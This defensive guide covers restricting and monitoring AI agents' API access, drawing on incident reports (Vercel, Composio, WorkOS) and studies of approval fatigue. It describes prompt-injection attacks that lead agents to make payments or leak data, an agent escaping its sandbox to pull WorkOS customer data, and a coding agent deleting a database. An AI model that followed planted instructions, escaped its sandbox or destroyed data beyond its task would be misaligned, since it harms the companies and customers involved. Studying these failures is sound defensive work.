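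Vendors depend on their customers as well. According to Metabase's account of the incident, *August 2026 Security Vulnerability* (Al-Sakran, 2026), the investigation began on August 3, when a customer reported an API key created outside normal working hours. Metabase then found that a single internet address had created keys for two customers in the same way. The customer knew its own working hours, but only Metabase could compare the two accounts. Metabase says the attacker compromised under 3% of its cloud customers, a figure that outsiders can't easily check. Al-Sakran also notes that the attack can take several forms, so a search for the pattern Metabase saw could miss others.

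A company that runs the software itself, or hosts it for others, has more records to examine. Scalingo, a hosting company whose customers run Metabase on its servers, investigated attacks on the same flaw. It started from its own records of web requests, according to its *SSB-2026-004* (2026), so it didn't have to wait for Metabase to send any.

Customers of a hosted service should ask the vendor for the original events instead of a summary. They also need to know which period and event types the vendor searched, what it searched for, which events had already expired and whether the log had any known gaps. If the vendor sends only its conclusion that no access occurred, the customer should report only that the vendor found no evidence of access.

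## Restricting what agents can reach through the API

An investigation can establish that an outsider opened a price list, but by then the outsider has seen the prices. Limits on API access can stop the call that shares the list. Setting them up takes seven decisions, and each adds a check that the agent has to pass:

| Decision | Check | What the agent receives if it fails | Where to look for the refusal |
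|---|---|---|---|
| Which applications may connect | Has the company approved this application? | An OAuth error and no token | The agent's error log |
| Who may consent | May this person connect this application? | An OAuth error and no token | The agent's error log |
| Scope | Does the token permit this action? | 403, often with the missing scopes | A gateway's log or the agent's telemetry |
| Lifetime | Has the token expired? | 401 | A gateway's log or the agent's telemetry |
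| Speed | How many requests has the agent made recently? | 429 ("too many requests"), often with a waiting time | A gateway's log or the agent's telemetry |
| Approval | Has a person approved this call? | A rejection from the agent's own software | The transcript |
| Revocation | Has someone canceled the token? | 401, or no new token when the old one expires | The audit log for the revocation, a gateway's log for later attempts |

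The last column gives the most likely places to find a record of a refusal, because audit logs tend to cover changes to the rules better than refusals. Notion logs an event when an owner turns its MCP allowlist on or off, or adds or removes a tool, but none of these events describes an attempt that the allowlist blocked. An administrator can use a test agent to trigger each kind of refusal and check what the platform records.

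### Which applications may connect, and who may approve them

On Notion's Enterprise Plan, the MCP allowlist blocks every outside AI tool that an administrator hasn't approved, according to Notion's help page *Notion MCP*. The restriction applies after members re-authenticate, so an administrator who turns it on during an incident should check whether older connections still work. To approve a tool that isn't in Notion's directory, an owner or administrator must first connect to Notion from it, according to the same page. This may give an untested tool an owner's access, so the owner should disconnect it after the test.

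An allowlist usually covers only one way of connecting. Notion's *Enterprise connection settings* describes a separate setting for the other connections that members can add. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, lets customers choose which domains can connect to its MCP server, but Atlassian's *New: Manage your own allowlist* notes that the control applies only to OAuth connections. An agent with an API token can still connect, so customers have to restrict those tokens separately.

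Salesforce used to let employees connect most outside applications themselves. In September 2025, amid a hacking campaign against its customers (Salesforce Ben, *Salesforce hardens connected apps security amid social engineering attacks*), it began letting most employees use a "connected app" only if an administrator has installed it, according to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025). Customers can't turn this restriction off.

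The rule exempts employees who had already authorized an app. They can keep using it without an installation, unless it signs in through the "device flow", a method meant for devices with limited input. An agent that someone connected in August 2025 may therefore still have access. Administrators can find such apps in a usage list and block them, which ends their sessions immediately. But the list may omit apps that nobody has used recently, according to *阿里云上的Salesforce 针对 Connected Apps 使用限制的变更及准备工作*, the documentation for Salesforce's service on Alibaba Cloud.

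Once an app is installed, every employee can authorize it by default. Salesforce recommends the stricter setting, under which administrators choose who gets access.

When Salesforce refuses an employee, the error they see depends on API Access Control, an older, optional allowlist for Salesforce's APIs. Without it, the employee sees a vague message about an OAuth error, and the reason, "app must be installed into org", appears only in the web address. With it, Salesforce sends the employee back to the app with the error `OAUTH_APP_BLOCKED`. The app's vendor can then record the refusal, possibly in a log that the customer can't see.

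Two permissions let trusted employees get around these limits. Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps lets them use apps that nobody has installed, and Use Any API Client also lets them use blocked apps. Salesforce announced on October 15, 2025, that it was deprecating Use Any API Client, according to CData's *If you use API Access Control, Salesforce change may stop DBAmp* (2025). CData, whose product connects to Salesforce, warned customers with API Access Control that connections relying on this permission could fail from November 4.

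In spring 2026, Salesforce also restricted the creation of new connected apps in favor of "external client apps". Salesforce's *Spring ’26 Release Architect Highlights* explains that an external client app doesn't exist in a customer's system until someone installs it, whereas employees of any customer could in theory use a connected app unless someone restricted it.

A company can also let administrators, rather than employees, decide which AI tools to connect. With Notion's enterprise-managed connections, an administrator approves a tool once in Okta, a sign-in service, and covered employees never see a consent screen. Notion logs each employee's first connection of this kind. This approval doesn't narrow the tool's access, which still covers everything the employee can open.

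### A token for reading invoices and drafting replies

Suppose an accounts department wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices and draft replies in Gmail. The invoices are 12,000 files in one folder of a workspace with 200,000 documents. The quickest setup is to give the agent a token that lets it do everything an employee in the department can do. A narrow token would let it only read that folder and create drafts.

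| If a thief or a planted instruction misuses the token | Workspace-wide token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Read contracts, payroll and other files | Everything the employee can open | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No |
| Delete or overwrite invoices | Yes | No |
| Share files outside the company | Yes | No |
| Write a misleading draft | Yes | Yes |
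| Send email as the employee | Yes | No |
| Read sign-in links and password resets in the mailbox | Yes | No |

An agent with the narrow token can still cause harm. An instruction hidden in one supplier's invoice could make it copy another supplier's prices into a draft, which the employee might send without reading closely. But the employee has a chance to notice the prices before sending the draft, and a thief who steals the token gets at most 6% of the documents.

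Many platforms don't offer a token this narrow. Gmail's `gmail.compose` scope permits sending as well as drafting, and Google classes it as high-risk. The company can instead use a small program that holds the Gmail token and gives the agent a single tool for creating drafts. If the agent tries to send a message, the program blocks the request and records the attempt. The attempt won't appear in Gmail's logs because the request never reaches Gmail.

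To restrict folder access, the company can give the agent its own account and share only the invoices with it. This works even where scopes are broad, because the platform also checks the account's permissions. On Salesforce, for example, MCP servers inherit the user's permissions, so an agent that connects as an administrator gets the administrator's permissions.

### When a permitted action serves the wrong purpose

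Surapani and colleagues describe an invoice agent that causes harm while using only valid credentials. A user asks it to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finances, without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the second agent makes the payment. The payment service can verify who called it but cannot detect that an email prompted the payment. Security researchers call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own authority.

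Their survey recommends replacing broad scopes with an "authorization envelope", a record of what the agent may do for a particular task. It lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far the agent may delegate the task. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the envelope allows a charge of up to $1,500 for that trip. The agent can buy an $847 ticket to Tokyo but not a ticket to another city, even though it has access to the same credit card for both. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), can already carry such details in a structured form, but companies and platforms lack a shared vocabulary for them.

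Surapani and colleagues also trace a refusal from start to finish. An employee asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the employee's salary to an outside address.

1. The assistant gets an envelope for reading that week's calendar, and nothing else.
2. It reads the invitations. The enforcement program labels their text as untrusted.
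3. The assistant tries to look up the salary. The program refuses, because the personnel system is outside the envelope and the request came from untrusted text.
4. The assistant tries to send the email. The program refuses again and records the rule that applied and the text that led to the attempt.
5. The employee sees the refusal and can confirm it, allow the action once or permit a narrower version.

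The program doesn't have to recognize the invitation as an attack. This is a major advantage over filters that search for malicious text, because an attacker can reword an instruction until a filter misses it.

What this program can decide depends on where the company puts it. At the mail service, it can tell only that the token is valid and the recipient is outside the company, so it has to refuse all outside mail or let this message through. Inside the agent's software, it can tell that the request began with an invitation, but a call that bypasses the software also bypasses the check. The survey therefore recommends checks in both places.

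The trace is a worked example, and the survey doesn't report a test of it. If the agent's own model writes the envelope, a planted instruction could cause it to write a wider one, so a person should approve the envelope or choose it from prepared templates. None of the 89 sources in the survey offers a way to limit what an agent can work out by combining several permitted reads. For the invoice agent, the company can still set fixed rules, such as no payments and no outside recipients except existing suppliers.

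### Token lifetime and speed

An access token often lasts an hour or less. Many agents also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. A one-hour access token stolen at a random moment will work for another 30 minutes on average, but a stolen refresh token or API key may work until someone revokes it.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* set a deadline of May 11, 2026, for partners to protect their refresh tokens. The rules cover only partners' apps that more than two customers use in production, so a company that wants the same protection for agents it builds has to choose those settings itself.

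- Each refresh token works only once, and Salesforce then replaces it. If a thief uses the token first, the real agent's next attempt fails, which should prompt someone to investigate.
- A refresh token expires after 30 days without use. This removes forgotten agents, but a thief who uses the token once a week can keep it alive.
- Salesforce accepts refresh tokens only from a list of at most 256 internet addresses. A stolen access token still works from anywhere until it expires, because this check applies only to requests for new tokens.

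A rate limit restricts how much a thief can take while a stolen credential works. At ten invoices per second, a thief could copy all 12,000 in 20 minutes. With a limit of 100 invoices an hour, the thief could take at most 100 with a one-hour token, or 4,800 with an API key that worked for two days. The limit should count records instead of requests, because a single request can return thousands of records, as one query in the Salesloft Drift thefts could.

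An agent that gets a 429 error usually waits and tries again, so the refusal slows it down without stopping it. Repeated 429s from an agent that normally reads 40 invoices a day are a good reason for an alert. For rarer actions, Surapani and colleagues suggest credentials with a maximum number of uses, such as a token that can send one message.

### Approval and revocation

Surapani and colleagues divide API calls by risk. Low-risk reads need only a narrow token and a log, and medium-risk operations need a check by the server. A person must approve only outside messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments. The approval screen should show the exact action, its details and the text that led the agent to propose it. It should also offer choices beyond yes and no, such as editing the recipient or approving the action only once.

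In its Model Context Protocol documentation, Notion advises users to turn on confirmation before actions that change content. The confirmation takes place in the agent's software, so Notion can't check that anyone gave it. Someone who steals the token can send the same request from another program without confirmation. Important actions should therefore be approved in a component that holds the token and uses it only after an approval is recorded.

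Administrators need to know what access exists before they can revoke it. Notion has one API that lists members' MCP connections with the time of their latest activity, and another that revokes them. The list leaves out internal connections that belong to the workspace, so a company may need a separate inventory of its own agents.

Companies should also test whether they can revoke an agent's access. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user gives an agent access to query a database for an hour, then revokes it after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, even if the agent saved its credentials. A query already running at minute 45 is a harder case, and a company should find out before an incident whether its platform stops such queries.

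### Vercel and Context.ai

In June 2025, Context.ai released an AI office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed those permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

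According to Trend Micro, the attack began around February 2026, when credential-stealing malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, called in CrowdStrike, notified one customer and shut the product down. Context.ai didn't learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

The attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store passwords and API keys (Vercel, 2026). Only variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive" were exposed. Vercel later searched its logs for reads of these variables and found more compromised accounts. It closed the incident on October 16.

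A consent rule could probably have blocked this route. Google lets administrators restrict services such as Gmail and Drive, so that employees can give access to them only to apps an administrator has marked as trusted. Restricting a service also revokes untrusted apps' existing tokens for it. Reviewing the list of connected apps is a much weaker control, because a new app typically takes 24 to 48 hours to appear there. The consent rule would not have blocked the same token if an administrator had reviewed the office suite and marked it as trusted.

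The effect of faster revocation is less clear. Shutting down Context.ai's servers didn't cancel the tokens, since Google had issued them and still accepted them. If Context.ai had revoked every token in March, any that the attacker hadn't yet used would have been useless, but neither company has published the date of the first misuse. Once the attacker controlled the employee's accounts, revoking the original token couldn't remove the attacker or make the decrypted keys secret again. Vercel told customers to replace those keys and warned that deleting a project or an account wasn't enough.

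### Composio's store of tokens

Composio connects other companies' agents to applications such as GitHub and Gmail, and it stores the tokens for those connections. On May 21, 2026, an attacker got into an internal AI tool Composio used to monitor its systems. The attacker moved from there to software that repairs broken connections, then ran their own code in the environment where Composio executes agents' tool calls.

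Composio (2026) reports that 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 connections to other applications were leaked. It says these made up 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of about 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use for Composio itself.

Composio revoked tokens for about 100 applications but couldn't revoke all of them. Google refused to cancel some tokens that a customer's administrator had approved for the whole company, so the customer had to remove the app in its own admin console. Composio also couldn't revoke most API keys for other services. It asked more than 50 providers to cancel credentials on their side.

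Hyperagent, a platform for AI agents, was a Composio customer. Its *Composio Security Incident* (2026) tells users that disconnecting an account removes the credential from Hyperagent but doesn't revoke it at the provider. Composio gives the same warning about its own delete function. A user who disconnects an account might reasonably believe that the token no longer works, but a thief could still use a stolen copy.

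An allowlist wouldn't have helped a company that had approved Composio, because the attacker used an approved application's tokens. Narrow scopes would have limited the damage from each stolen token. Restricting tokens to Composio's IP addresses would have stopped an attacker who used them from elsewhere, but possibly not one running code inside Composio. The most reliable protection was to give Composio fewer tokens. Mintlify (2026), another customer, had to replace credentials for its Slack agent, but its GitHub and GitLab connections never went through Composio, so the breach didn't expose them.

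The attack also shows why permission to read mail can be as powerful as a password. Composio found that the attacker used employees' Gmail tokens to sign in to other systems through "magic links", which are emailed links that log in whoever clicks them. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can therefore open any account that sends such links there. Composio recommends turning off magic links for secondary systems.

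Since the breach, Composio has let customers manage their own encryption keys and has stored its API keys only as hashes. These measures make a copied database less useful to an attacker, but they help less if the attacker controls the program that uses the tokens, because that program needs usable tokens to work.

### The credential that reads the logs

A thief could use a log collector's token to learn who works on what, which agents exist and when nobody is watching. The token should be read-only. Notion's Model Context Protocol reference includes a suitably narrow scope, `mcp-client-connection:read`, which lets a program list members' AI connections. The program that monitors connections doesn't need to revoke them, so an administrator should keep that permission in a separate credential for emergencies.

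The company should store the log credential where neither the agents nor the people who run them can read it. In the Vercel breach, a log-reading key in an ordinary environment variable would have been exposed along with the application's other settings, while Vercel's "sensitive" option prevents anyone from reading a value after it is stored. Because log collectors usually run on a fixed server, the company can also restrict the credential to that server's address.

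Finally, the platform should log each use of the credential. Notion records the automated account behind every action taken with an admin token, so an administrator can filter for everything one program did. Most of these events aren't in the SIEM stream, so someone has to check them in Notion. Notion also logs exports of the audit log. A useful alert would go off when the credential is active outside its normal schedule, or when someone exports the log by hand during an incident without the investigator's knowledge.

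### Whether tight limits backfire

The main objection to these limits is that agents are useful because they can choose their own steps, and every limit removes some of them. Even rare false flags add up over a long task. At the 1.2% false-flag rate in the Aegis tests, a task with 50 calls has only a 55% chance of finishing without an interruption, if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 95%.

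Surapani and colleagues add that studies almost always omit the rate of false refusals, although a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks. Composio's customers experienced false refusals after its breach, when Composio restricted existing API keys to IP addresses that each customer had used in the previous two weeks. People on a VPN got 403 errors with valid keys. The restriction was sensible in an emergency, but if a company did this every week, its employees would soon look for a way around it.

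Employees who can't get an approved agent to work may set up a shadow agent with a personal account or a copied key, which leaves the company with less control than before. Surapani and colleagues accept that heavy-handed rules lead employees to run agents in secret. They propose making registration quick and narrow credentials easy to get, so that the approved route takes less effort than the unapproved one.

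Loose rules don't prevent the problem either. Vercel's settings let an employee connect an outside AI tool with full permissions, and the employee did so. Blocking an app and telling users how to request access is probably better than letting them connect any app. Google lets administrators write the message a blocked user sees, and Salesforce suggests asking users for the app's name and why they need it. If someone answers these requests within a day, most employees have little reason to work around the block.

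Before enforcing new limits, a company can also check whether they would block legitimate work. For two weeks, it lets every call through and records which ones the limits would have refused. If the invoice agent would have failed 30 times because some suppliers' files are in a second folder, the administrator adds that folder to the agent's scope. The administrator should keep the rule if the agent would have failed only once, when it tried to open the payroll file.

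## Deciding what to log and what to block

An agent that can't do anything risky usually can't do much work either, so a company has to allow some risky actions and rely on the log to limit the harm. The log can alert someone in time to stop the agent, show what needs repair, deter people from misusing agents, and help the company write better rules.

Repair works best when the platform also keeps old versions. Suppose an agent overwrites the phone numbers of 400 customers. The log identifies the 400 records, and an administrator restores only those from a backup. Without the log, the administrator might have to restore the whole database and lose the changes employees made that day. The backup is also necessary because a log that contains only metadata can't supply the old numbers. In the PocketOS case, an AI coding agent deleted a company's database of car rental records. Even a complete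 log of the deletion wouldn't have contained those records. According to Security Magazine, the agent had keys that only a highly privileged user should have.

Improving the rules helps more with agents than with people. If a log shows that an agent emailed the wrong list, an administrator can add a rule that covers all 200 of the company's agents the same day, while retraining 200 employees would take months. But agents with the same model and instructions tend to make the same mistake, so many may have made it before anyone writes the rule.

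### Whom a record deters

Logs deter people who expect consequences for what the logs show. An employee leaving for a competitor has a good reason not to have an agent copy the customer list if they know the log names the person who delegated the task. A vendor whose agent keeps deleting files can lose contracts when customers check their logs. The agent itself has no job or money to lose, so a logged event doesn't change its later behavior unless someone reads the log and changes the agent's instructions, permissions or model.

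Mentioning monitoring in a model's instructions might change how it behaves, but a planted instruction could counteract this. Training the next version on logs of bad behavior might also help, but that depends on the developer and may take months. An administrator can't count on either to prevent a particular deletion.

People are also harder to deter when an agent does the work. Someone who hides an instruction in an invoice may never appear in the customer's log, and an employee can blame the agent for a deletion they wanted. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece, describes an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous agent. No person makes the decisions during such an attack, so fear of discovery can't change them, though it can still make people more careful when they set up an agent.

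Telling employees that the log records their names takes almost no effort and probably prevents some misuse, but it doesn't justify giving the agent wider access.

### How much happens before someone stops the agent

An alert limits harm only if someone stops the agent before it finishes. The number of records affected by then is:

*records affected before a stop = rate × (log delay + alert delay + human review + revocation)*

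The log delay is the time from an event until it appears in the log or SIEM, and the alert delay is the time from then until a rule raises an alert. Human review lasts until someone decides to stop the agent, and revocation lasts until the agent's credential stops working.

Suppose an agent misreads a request and starts overwriting customer records at 300 a minute. The log delay, the alert delay and the revocation take five minutes each, and the human review takes 30. The agent runs for 45 minutes and overwrites 13,500 records. The table shows how different improvements would change that number:

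| Improvement | Records per minute | Minutes until the stop | Records affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 45 | 13,500 |
| Events reach the log in one minute instead of five | 300 | 41 | 12,300 |
| A program revokes the token without waiting for a person | 300 | 15 | 4,500 |
| Rate limit of 60 records a minute | 60 | 45 | 2,700 |
| Rate limit and automatic revocation | 60 | 15 | 900 |
| Token without the scope to change customer records | 0 | 45 | 0 |

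A faster log makes little difference here because human review takes two-thirds of the time. Automatic revocation saves much more time, but it will sometimes stop an agent making an approved bulk change, so a company that uses it should make agents easy to restart. Removing the scope works no matter how slow the log and the analysts are, but only if the agent doesn't need that scope for its job.

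Thirty minutes for human review is optimistic. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. On average, an alert waited 55 minutes before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took another 75. With these averages, the agent in the example would run for 145 minutes and overwrite 43,500 records. With the medians, 23 and 45 minutes, it would overwrite about 24,900. Analysts should therefore have permission to suspend an agent as soon as they open an alert, before they know what went wrong.

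The formula's result is also capped at the number of records the agent's token can reach. A thief who copies the 12,000 invoices from the earlier example at 300 a minute finishes in 40 minutes. Stopping the thief after 45 minutes protects none of them, and neither does responding five minutes faster. A rate limit can make the same alert useful, because at 60 invoices a minute, a 45-minute response protects 9,300 of them.

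### The WorkOS incident

WorkOS sells sign-in and audit log software to developers. In October 2026, an AI agent from outside the company got into an internal tool that WorkOS's sales and customer teams used to look up accounts. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 25 | First confirmed unauthorized access to the tool's API |
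| October 30 | The agent retrieves records in bulk. After it has finished, an employee notices unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS traces the queries to the tool and removes public access |
| October 30–31 | WorkOS secures the tool's authentication, replaces or revokes credentials for connected services and restricts access to all its internal tools |
| November 2 | WorkOS publishes its first notice and begins notifying customers |
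| November 3–5 | A security researcher contacts WorkOS, accepts responsibility and supplies evidence |
| November 6 | WorkOS publishes the cause |

The tool combined data from WorkOS's customer database and its support and communication systems. The agent therefore exposed names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with account histories, product usage data, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. A few support messages also contained the email addresses of customers' own users. WorkOS found that the incident affected only sales and support data, and an independent forensics firm confirmed this. WorkOS hasn't said how many customers were affected.

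The company named four gaps in its protections:

| Gap | Type of control missing | What the control could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet could reach the API | Preventive | Kept the agent from sending requests |
| The API accepted a predictable credential meant for local development | Preventive | Kept the agent from signing in |
| The API had no rate limit | Preventive | Slowed the bulk retrieval |
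| Monitoring didn't detect the activity soon enough | Detective | Alerted WorkOS before or during the bulk retrieval |

Either of the first two controls would probably have stopped this attack without anyone watching. The rate limit would not have been enough without detection, because an agent limited to 100 records an hour could still have taken 12,000 in five days.

The incident is also a good argument for detection. Five days passed between the first access and the bulk retrieval, enough time for even a slow security team to respond. An alert on the first use of a development credential in production might have prevented most of the loss. Instead, WorkOS relied on an employee who happened to notice heavy traffic in another system.

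The logs were more useful afterward. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported that an unidentified person had used an AI-assisted attack framework. The researcher who came forward had been running security benchmarks with ARTEX, an AI framework for testing whether systems can be broken into. When WorkOS asked, the researcher handed over request details, timestamps and other traces of the activity. WorkOS and the forensics firm matched this evidence with WorkOS's logs and confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible.

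Logs that match the researcher's account can't confirm that the data is gone or that nobody else received it, so WorkOS has only the researcher's word for both. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) notes that the claim of an accidental escape also comes from the researcher, and that neither side has publicly explained how the agent got out of its test environment. If the escape was accidental, WorkOS's logs couldn't have deterred the attack, because nobody decided to attack WorkOS.

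According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS's repairs included blocking internet access to all its internally developed tools. The company is also adding alerts for unusual access and controls to keep development credentials out of production. On November 3, it began testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX.

### Unread alerts

The timing formula applies only if someone responds to the alert, and security teams ignore many alerts. In Kohgadai's survey, organizations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) puts the share at nearly half, citing a 2025 SANS survey. A Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security professionals found 63%, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. These figures may be somewhat high, because Vectra AI and Prophet Security sell products for this problem and a vendor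 sponsored the SANS paper.

The workload explains much of this. SANS Institute calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. Kohgadai reports that 40% of respondents had turned off, or might turn off, a detection rule because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. Collecting more data doesn't help by itself. According to Swimlane's *SANS SOC Survey Infographic* (2025), 42% of security teams put all incoming data into a SIEM, often with no plan for retrieving or managing it.

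Unread alerts can matter more than slow ones. Suppose the token in the overwriting example reaches 50,000 customer records. If analysts respond to 72% of such alerts after 45 minutes and never open the rest, the expected number of affected records is:

0.72 × 13,500 + 0.28 × 50,000 = 23,720

The unread alerts account for 14,000 of these. A limit of 60 records a minute reduces the total only to about 15,900, because an agent that nobody stops will still reach all 50,000 records, in 14 hours instead of three. Real teams do better if they investigate the most serious alerts first. A company should therefore give alerts about bulk exports and deletions their own queue, with a named person on duty, and suspend the agent automatically if that person doesn't respond.

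In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to involve a risk of data exposure, downtime or business disruption. Even when someone sees a warning, they may not stop the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such a case.

Some intrusions produce no useful alert. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to detect an intrusion rose to 14 days, from 11 the year before. An agent reading only one record a minute would read 20,160 records in that time.

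### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve each action avoids the delay, because the agent waits for approval. But people who see too many requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't by itself show that they approve carelessly, because if one action in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, but they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

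Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since most testers who had seen few prompts also approved the command. The testers knew they were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

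People do better when reviewing is their main task and bad requests are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a third version, which summarized the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24.2%, but the study was too small to show that the summary itself made the difference.

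Participants took longer to decide when they had better information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the summary. Participants also refused legitimate requests more often, 14.2% of the time with the summary compared with 8.3% with the ordinary prompt.

Approval prompts often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, the paper points out that approving `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code the script contains.

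People who set rules for an agent in advance blocked fewer of its unrequested actions than people who reviewed every action, in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or deny every action and blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and blocked about 40%.

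The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But participants also let the agent read bank transactions and permanently delete a work file. Participants in all the groups reported high control, so employees' feeling in control is poor evidence that the rules work. For company data, an administrator should decide as many cases as possible in advance rather than leave them to employees.

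### What approval costs

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a month and one in 10,000 causes a $50,000 loss, so the company expects one such loss a month. It can log every action and repair the damage afterward, or it can have an employee approve each action, at a cost of $2 in staff time per action.

If the company can recover 90% of the loss, relying on the log costs $5,000 a month. Approval costs $20,000, so it doesn't pay even if reviewers catch every harmful action. If the company can recover nothing, relying on the log costs $50,000, and approval pays if reviewers catch more than 40% of the harm. In general, approval pays when the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, *q*, satisfies:

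*q* > *c* / (*pL*(1 − *r*))

Here *c* is the cost of one approval, *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *L* is the loss and *r* is the share of the loss the company can recover. In the example with no recovery, the right side is 2 / (0.0001 × 50,000), or 0.4.

The three studies lead to very different answers for irreversible harm:

| Reviewers perform as in | Share caught | Loss prevented per month | Net of the $20,000 cost |
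|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | $6,800 | −$13,200 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | $22,500 | +$2,500 |
| Yan, a decision on every action | 59.6% | $29,800 | +$9,800 |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of effects | 75.8% | $37,900 | +$17,900 |

The first row is probably closest to real work. In the other two studies, 39% to 50% of requests were bad, so participants had good reason to stay alert, unlike a reviewer who sees one harmful action in 10,000. The table also leaves out the cost of refusing legitimate requests. If reviewers refuse 8.3% of them and each refusal costs $10 to sort out, that adds about $8,300 a month, which more than cancels the gain in the second row.

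The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of $2 per decision, which equals two minutes of work at $60 an hour. If a decision takes 39 seconds and causes no other interruption, it costs 65 cents, and reviewers need to catch only 13% of the harm. But an employee who has to stop other work to answer each prompt may lose much more than 39 seconds.

Requiring approval for fewer actions improves the result more than any change to the prompt. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible and account for all the irreversible harm. Reviewing only these costs $1,000 a month and breaks even if reviewers catch 2% of the harm. Even at the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the company spends $1,000 to prevent $6,800 in losses. Reviewers also see about 25 requests per working day instead of 500, so they should catch more of the harm.

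A program can review the rest. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Blocking the same share in the example would save $44,500 a month, before subtracting the cost of the check and its mistakes. Anthropic was testing its own product on coding commands, so the rate may not hold for agents that edit customer records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

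Averages can also hide a loss that the company couldn't survive. If one action in a million causes a $5 million loss, the expected cost is the same $50,000 a month, but the loss happens about once every eight years. For most of that time, the log will show no such loss. A small company should block such an action even if, on average, approval saves barely more than it costs.

### What rules miss

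Preventive rules work only for actions that someone foresaw. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a rule that checks either one lets the file through. Someone can see the violation only by connecting the file to the earlier step that created it.

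A monitor built by researchers records which data each file comes from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and blocking actions with it reduced unsafe results from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A company needs records for prevention because a monitor like this one can't judge the final action without a reliable record of the earlier ones.

Automatic blocking rules also make mistakes. Yan tested a program that reads tools' descriptions and sorts them into categories such as spending and deleting. In simulations of rules that prohibited a category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the share of missed tools to 11%, but caused unnecessary prompts or blocks for 7% of the tools outside the category. This review couldn't catch mistakes that the program made with high confidence.

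The number of blocked actions doesn't show how well a rule works. At the software company Gusto, an automatic check refuses at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. Someone would have to read a sample of the refused actions to find out how many were dangerous, and a sample of the allowed actions to find harm that the rule missed.

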